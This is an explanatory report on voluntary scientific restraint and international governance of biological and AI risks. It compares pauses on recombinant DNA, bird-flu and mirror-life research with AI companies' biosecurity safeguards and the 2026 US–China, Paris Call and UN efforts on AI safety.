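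Scientists agree least about the research that leads towards mirror life. They mainly dispute whether to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in every cell. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for a decade because it could make new drugs easier to produce. He considers it far removed from a living organism, whereas Glass thinks it would greatly shorten the 10 to 30 years that creating mirror life is expected to take. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a workshop in September 2025 where participants also disagreed. Andrew Ellington, a Texan biochemist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, still suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

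Some scientists reject the warning's premise. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the evidence of immune evasion is weak and that several common antibiotics should still work. If more researchers agree with him, or if a company finds a profitable use for mirror cells, fewer people will feel bound by the promise. Two years of restraint is encouraging, but nobody can build mirror cells yet, so it does not show that the restraint would last if either happened.

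### What scientists have promised about AI

In March 2024 a group of protein designers published commitments on the use of AI in their field. More than 90 scientists had signed at the launch, including the future Nobel laureate David Baker. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to help improve screening. They did not name any tool or ability they would refuse to develop, and they set up no body to check whether signatories kept the commitments.

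The promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders is the most useful of these, because a university could check compliance against its invoices and because it gives careful suppliers more customers. It is also easy for signatories to keep, since most large suppliers already screen. The survey that found safeguards on only 3% of biological AI tools shows that the commitments had not made safeguards normal across the field. It does not show that signatories broke their promises, because many developers never signed.

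About 40 people signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in July 2025, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao and one employee each from Anthropic and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. They warned that AI could help people design pathogens worse than any in nature, and called on governments, companies and scientists to develop safeguards together. They signed as individuals, so the statement does not bind their employers, and it contains no specific promise that anyone could check.

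The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, produced more detailed proposals in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement. The participants wanted developers to limit the most hazardous biological capabilities and datasets to vetted users, and to research and adopt ways of filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models. They also wanted governments to make DNA screening mandatory and to test leading models themselves, so that important judgements were "not left to developers alone". The signatories made no promises about their own work, so the statement is better evidence of agreement among experts in rival countries about what to do than of voluntary restraint.

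More than 100 experts, some of them from AI companies, met at Asilomar that same month to discuss nuclear and biological risks. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to assess new capabilities before release, but only the conference secretariat adopted the principles. Many of the biologists at the first Asilomar meeting in 1975 ran the laboratories in question and could stop the experiments themselves, whereas most experts who now sign statements about AI do not control the leading models.

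### Safeguards that companies adopted as a precaution

AI companies do control those models, and the safeguards against biological misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added in 2025 resemble the biologists' pauses. Like the scientists in 1974, the companies gave something up because of a danger they could not rule out. But they restricted only a small part of what their models do and kept selling the rest.

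Herzog and colleagues observe that the industry has "often stopped short" of restricting models with high commercial value. But they also report that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted public access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A company may therefore give up sales when its own tests have demonstrated an immediate danger. The evidence about biological risk has been more ambiguous.

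From May 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse at the company's invitation and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Such tests can lead to fixes, but the company can end the arrangement, and the testers cannot order it to withdraw a model.

| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
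| Protein-design commitments, March 2024 | More than 90 scientists at launch | To avoid harmful research and buy DNA only from suppliers that screen | Nobody |
| AIxBio Global Forum statement, July 2025 | About 40 experts, as individuals | Nothing specific; they called for safeguards | Nobody |
| London statement, April 2026 | Scientists and governance experts | Nothing about their own work; they made recommendations to states and developers | Nobody |
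| Company safeguards, from 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extra protection on models that might help with biological weapons | The companies, with some outside testing by invitation |

### Why mirror life is an easier case than AI

The same four questions show why a pause on capable AI models would be harder to maintain than any of the three in biology:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | Mirror life, since 2024 | Capable AI models |
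|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | Few laboratories | Few laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies, and more within months |
| What they give up | Months of research time | A year of research time | A scientific ambition | Sales, investment and a lead over rivals |
| Whether others would notice a breach | Probably, on publication | Probably, on publication | Uncertain | Weak public safeguards, yes; secret training, often not |
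| Whether funders support restraint | Yes | Yes, in the United States | Several do | Mostly not |

Profit is much of the reason that restraint is harder for AI companies than for biologists. A biologist who abandons mirror bacteria can apply for a grant to study something else, but an AI company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing can't stop selling its best models for long. Its investors and customers want more capable models, whereas the agencies that paid for recombinant DNA and bird-flu research had no product to sell. Most of those agencies were part of government, so even the voluntary pauses in biology had some state power behind them.

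The useful and dangerous parts of mirror-life research are also much easier to separate than the useful and dangerous abilities of a general AI model. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the opposite is true of mirror bacteria. Scientists can therefore ban the bacteria and keep the molecules, even if they disagree about mirror ribosomes.

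Voluntary restraint will probably last longer if companies only have to refuse a small set of dangerous requests than if they have to withhold a whole model. There is almost no legitimate market for help with making a weapon, just as there is almost none for mirror bacteria. However, a single open-weight model released without safeguards could still make these refusals ineffective.

### Whether voluntary norms lead to law

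People who favour voluntary commitments often see them as a first step. For mirror life, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American policy institute, argues that a code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders could prepare the way for stronger government action. Others worry that such promises make legislation seem unnecessary, and there is historical evidence for both views.

NIH issued its recombinant DNA rules only 16 months after Asilomar, building on the scientists' work, but the rules applied only to research at institutions that received NIH funding. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered private companies too. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none became law. Asilomar therefore helped NIH set conditions on public funding and also helped researchers argue that they needed nothing stricter. The bird-flu pause likewise led to funding conditions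 but no general law.

The DNA suppliers' voluntary protocol gave officials a working method to copy, but 17 years passed before the American government issued a policy with independent testing. AI safety frameworks became law faster, within about two years in California, but such laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own plans and largely let them choose the safeguards.

In these cases, voluntary norms led most readily to rules that wrote down what leading laboratories or companies already did, and much less readily to rules for people who had never agreed to the norms. The heads of leading AI companies have backed a law on DNA screening, but their support for binding limits on the release of their models would be better evidence that their own safeguards prepare the way for law. The scientists in London wanted such limits for models with dangerous hacking abilities to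 be set in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

Governments have an unusual chance to legislate on mirror life before anyone has a product to defend. American and Chinese experts have jointly said that such organisms "should never be created", and the British government has promised to work on the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, is drafting recommendations. Options under discussion elsewhere include a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the length of mirror DNA that suppliers may sell. A ban on mirror organisms would face little opposition today, but a limit on mirror ribosomes would be harder to agree on because some laboratories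 already want to build them, and harder still if drug companies begin to depend on them.

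## A few powerful states or all of them: the talks of 2026

Governments that want to ban mirror life or make AI companies test their models have to decide which other countries to bring into the agreement. A small group can agree more easily because fewer governments can object, but attackers may turn to the countries it leaves out. In 2026 the United States and China held bilateral talks on AI, while France and the UN Secretary-General promoted wider arrangements.

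An example with invented figures shows how the best number of members can change. Suppose every member must accept a proposed agreement, and each government would do so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Suppose also that the two leading states host 60% of the AI tools an attacker could use, the top five host 75% and the top twenty host 95%. The last two columns show the chance of reaching an agreement multiplied by the chance that an attacker then finds only controlled tools.

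| Members | Chance that all accept | Tools covered | Protection if the attacker tries one tool | Protection if the attacker tries three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 60% | 49% | 17% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 44% | 25% |
| 20 | 12% | 95% | 12% | 10% |

The agreement between two states works best against an attacker who tries one tool, because governments are most likely to reach it. If the attacker tries three tools, the agreement among five states works better, since each gap matters more. The agreement among twenty does worst in both cases because the states will probably not reach one.

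The example assumes that governments get only one attempt, but in practice a few states can settle the terms and then invite others. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1971, when they submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which nearly every country later joined.

### The case for few participants

Lewis, who doubts that AI adds much to the biological threat, argues that an international agreement is unlikely unless several conditions hold. First, the parties must see the same danger. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He credits that shared fear with a generation of arms agreements.

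Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fits this view. The BWC fits it less well, because no biological crisis led the United States to give up its biological weapons. Lewis's low estimate of the danger also affects his argument, because governments that share it have little reason to negotiate in a group of any size.

The parties must also agree that the danger needs action. At the end of August, Lewis wrote that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China seemed to think it could manage the risks without pausing development. Within a month, China had agreed to a dialogue with the United States on those risks. This weakens his claim that China was unwilling to talk, although agreeing to talk is much easier than accepting limits. The United States was also reluctant to act.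 In September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Lewis then argues for few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to ask to join any talks between the United States and China. He would not let business leaders take part on equal terms with states, since that "risks turning negotiations into seminars". But AI companies control the models and know the most about them, so governments will need their advice on what a test can measure, even if the companies have no vote.

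Finally, Lewis thinks any AI agreement without China would have limited value. For general models this is hard to dispute, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight ones. But he warns that China might use negotiations to slow the United States. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

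A limit on training computation could be open to the same tactic, because it would mainly restrict the country with more chips. DNA screening would be harder to exploit in this way. Suppliers in Shanghai and California would both have to check their orders, and neither China nor the United States would lose a military advantage.

### What an agreement between two countries would miss

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the leading general models. It would do much less about biological design tools and DNA suppliers, which are spread across many more countries. Someone refused by American and Chinese companies could still look for a model, design tool or supplier in a third country.

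Companies in those countries might also gain from staying outside. If American and Chinese developers restricted some biological work, a developer elsewhere could win the customers they turned away. The two governments could respond by making safeguards a condition of selling in their markets, much as American policy does for DNA suppliers. They would have more influence together than alone, but other countries could reasonably object to rules they had no part in writing.

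The Security Council offers one way to combine a small negotiation with wide coverage. A binding resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the five permanent members, so a deal among the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could create a legal duty for all 193 UN members. Resolution 1540 created such a duty on terrorism and smuggling. A new duty on AI would need Russia's consent, and the slow progress of national laws since Resolution 1540 suggests that it would take years to have much effect in countries with few trained officials.

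Russia has joined one small forum. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for more than an hour. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) described the meeting as either a possible turning point in world history or "a quickly forgotten photo op". Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements on energy and nuclear risks. The three leaders could in principle discuss biology too, and their support would remove some of the main obstacles in the BWC talks, but their governments accuse one another of secret biological weapons work.

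### How a lead in AI can look like a threat

Accusations like these can grow even if nobody is building a weapon. A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which then arms or withdraws from cooperation. The first country takes that response as proof that it was right to worry.

In his September essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton explains how American policy on AI could start such a cycle in biology:

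1. The same biological tools serve medicine and weapons, so seeing a country use them reveals almost nothing about its intentions.
2. Other governments therefore judge its intentions from its wider strategy.
3. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival's actions, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.
4. Prominent Americans, from Senator Ted Cruz to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, want to keep the country's lead in AI and lock China out of the gains. Some leading figures also say that AI has a 10 to 25% chance of ending humanity.
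5. China may therefore see its exclusion as a threat, whatever the United States says, and may conclude that the United States is more likely to want biological weapons.

The last step depends on perception, as a short calculation shows. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 5% chance that the United States wants biological weapons. They then see it pursue superiority in AI for biology, which they think a country that wanted such weapons would do 90% of the time. If they think a peaceful country would do so 60% of the time, for profit or prestige, their estimate rises only to 7%, which is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6). If they think a peaceful country would do so only 20% of the time, it rises to 19%. Officials who underestimate the innocent motives for the same American behaviour therefore become much more alarmed.

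Governments have acted on mistaken readings of dual-use evidence before. In 1998 the United States bombed what appears to have been an ordinary pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, partly because of satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis describes the plant as a suspected biological weapons site, but American officials said at the time that they had found an ingredient for nerve gas.

Paxton describes what China might come to believe but gives no evidence that its officials already think this way. The two countries already distrusted each other's biological work, as their disputes over compliance with the BWC show. AI could therefore add to that distrust, but this does not prove that it has.

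He links the danger to pursuing superiority without appropriate safeguards, or with safeguards that China does not perceive objectively. Filters on a public chatbot would do little to reassure a foreign government, because the American armed forces could use a copy without them. Openness about biodefence research would be more convincing, because a country with a secret weapons programme would have more to lose by being open. But openness would also expose the secrets that have led governments to resist biological inspections.

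### Whether a shared enemy helps

The United States and China might avoid much of this suspicion by working together only to prevent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. Each government may gain by cheating on an agreement to limit weapons, but each is safer if the other stops a terrorist, so cooperation against terrorism is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

Experts from both countries took this approach in February 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) had brought specialists together for "Track II" talks, in which people discuss policy without representing their governments. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) contains seven recommendations to the international community. The first is to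 make the prevention of non-state misuse a shared priority. The others include:

- joint international assessment of new biological risks, including those from AI;
- investment in technical safeguards for AI used in biology;
- mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws;
- shared standards for overseeing dual-use research;
- national and international rules against mirror life.

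Either government could act on the screening proposal without the other's permission, but neither yet requires every supplier to screen. NTI and CACDA set no dates for their recommendations and did not address either country's military research.

Chinese government bodies have expressed a similar concern about non-state attackers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive information on such weapons out of their training data. These documents are evidence for the shared sense of danger that Lewis requires, at least where the attacker is not a state.

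The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public inside China and deal largely with content. They therefore do little about someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI found weaker refusals in GLM-5.2, which suggests that the guidance has not yet brought Chinese safeguards up to the American level.

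Focusing on non-state attackers does more to remove the security dilemma for DNA screening than for access to AI models. A DNA supplier that checks its customers gives away no military secrets and threatens nobody. But if Anthropic blocks scientists in countries it does not serve, it could see this as a precaution against misuse, while their governments could see it as part of an effort to hold back their science. Anthropic's home country and the scientists' country would have to agree on which laboratories were legitimate, and their answer depends on how far their governments trust each other.

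Joint risk assessment is also difficult because American officials would have to reveal something about what a model can do to warn China that it gives dangerous help with viruses. Biodefence is harder still, because research on how a terrorist might attack can look like offensive research. The two governments can start from their shared concern about terrorists, but they would still suspect each other.

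### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted specialists afterwards, who were unsure how promising the new channels were (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July some former American officials were defending the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but it also gives China a reason to reveal less.

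Before Xi visited Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the leaders met, both governments announced that they had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China wrote "AI".

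*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working-level contacts could make relations more stable. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

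In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict. They could succeed at this without making any AI model safer. Lonergan does not consider them arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development.

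In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the November exchange to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange or explained who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side would do after an alert.

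Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The public record of what they agreed on AI consists mostly of short remarks:

- Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology.
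- Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

Bessent's account of the military understanding leaves its scope unclear. He first referred to "any military decisions" and later to any "major military operation", which would cover far fewer cases. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In 2024 the two countries made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither a military agreement nor a separate session of the AI dialogue.

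None of these published statements on AI mentions biology. It could fall under the "misuse and abuse of AI", which China's September statement said the two countries could jointly prevent, or under Bessent's proposed exchange on testing. Officials may have discussed it in private, but nothing on the public record commits either government to a biological safeguard.

The incident channel could still be useful in biology if the two governments agreed on what to report. If an American company closed the account of someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and that person then opened an account with a Chinese company, a quick warning could lead the Chinese company to refuse to help. However, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, and a government might not count a blocked attempt as serious. An outbreak would clearly count, but by then a warning would be too late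 to prevent it.

Without common criteria, an alert could also do harm. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. An unexplained outbreak near a laboratory would carry the same danger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. In biology, the two sides could begin by sharing methods for checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests, without sharing the results for their most advanced models.

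Rivalry between the United States and China makes even this harder. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that an American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. There may be good reasons for both policies, but Paxton expects China to read signals of this kind as threats. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

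### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two broader initiatives appeared in the same month. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

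The companies' signatures partly make up for the American government's absence, because OpenAI and Anthropic can open their models to testers without waiting for a treaty. But the phrase "where appropriate" allows them to decide that a test is unnecessary. China's absence is harder to make up for, since none of its leading developers signed either. The Paris Call avoids some of the difficulty of a large group by requiring little of its members, but it still leaves out the two most important states.

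UN Secretary-General António Guterres went much further on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could include countries that a deal between the United States and China would leave out, and give poorer countries a say in the rules. It does not yet have any members or a text.

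The next table compares these efforts by who takes part, what they have to do, and what happens if they do not.

| Effort | Who has joined | What it commits them to | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Talks, and alerts about incidents that they have not publicly defined | None announced |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Two leaders, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in major military action | None announced |
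| NTI and CACDA statement | Two non-governmental organisations | Nothing; it contains recommendations | None |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Chinese bodies, as guidance for developers | Nothing legally binding | None under the framework itself |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | None reported |
| UN proposal | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Undecided; Guterres wants independent oversight |

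Neither small groups nor large ones have yet produced a binding duty or a penalty, so the number of participants cannot be the only obstacle. The United States and China needed to satisfy only each other, yet they did not publicly define even the threshold for an alert. Lewis would probably see this as a lack of shared fear or political will. The omission also fits the view that both governments want some protection from AI's dangers without giving up any of their freedom to compete.

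The one-year deadline for a UN framework looks very short, given that the BWC working group and the annex on sharing viruses and vaccines both missed their first target dates. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to lead the effort. The annex and the BWC review conference are also due in 2027, so countries with only a few specialists in biology and AI would have to negotiate on all three at once.
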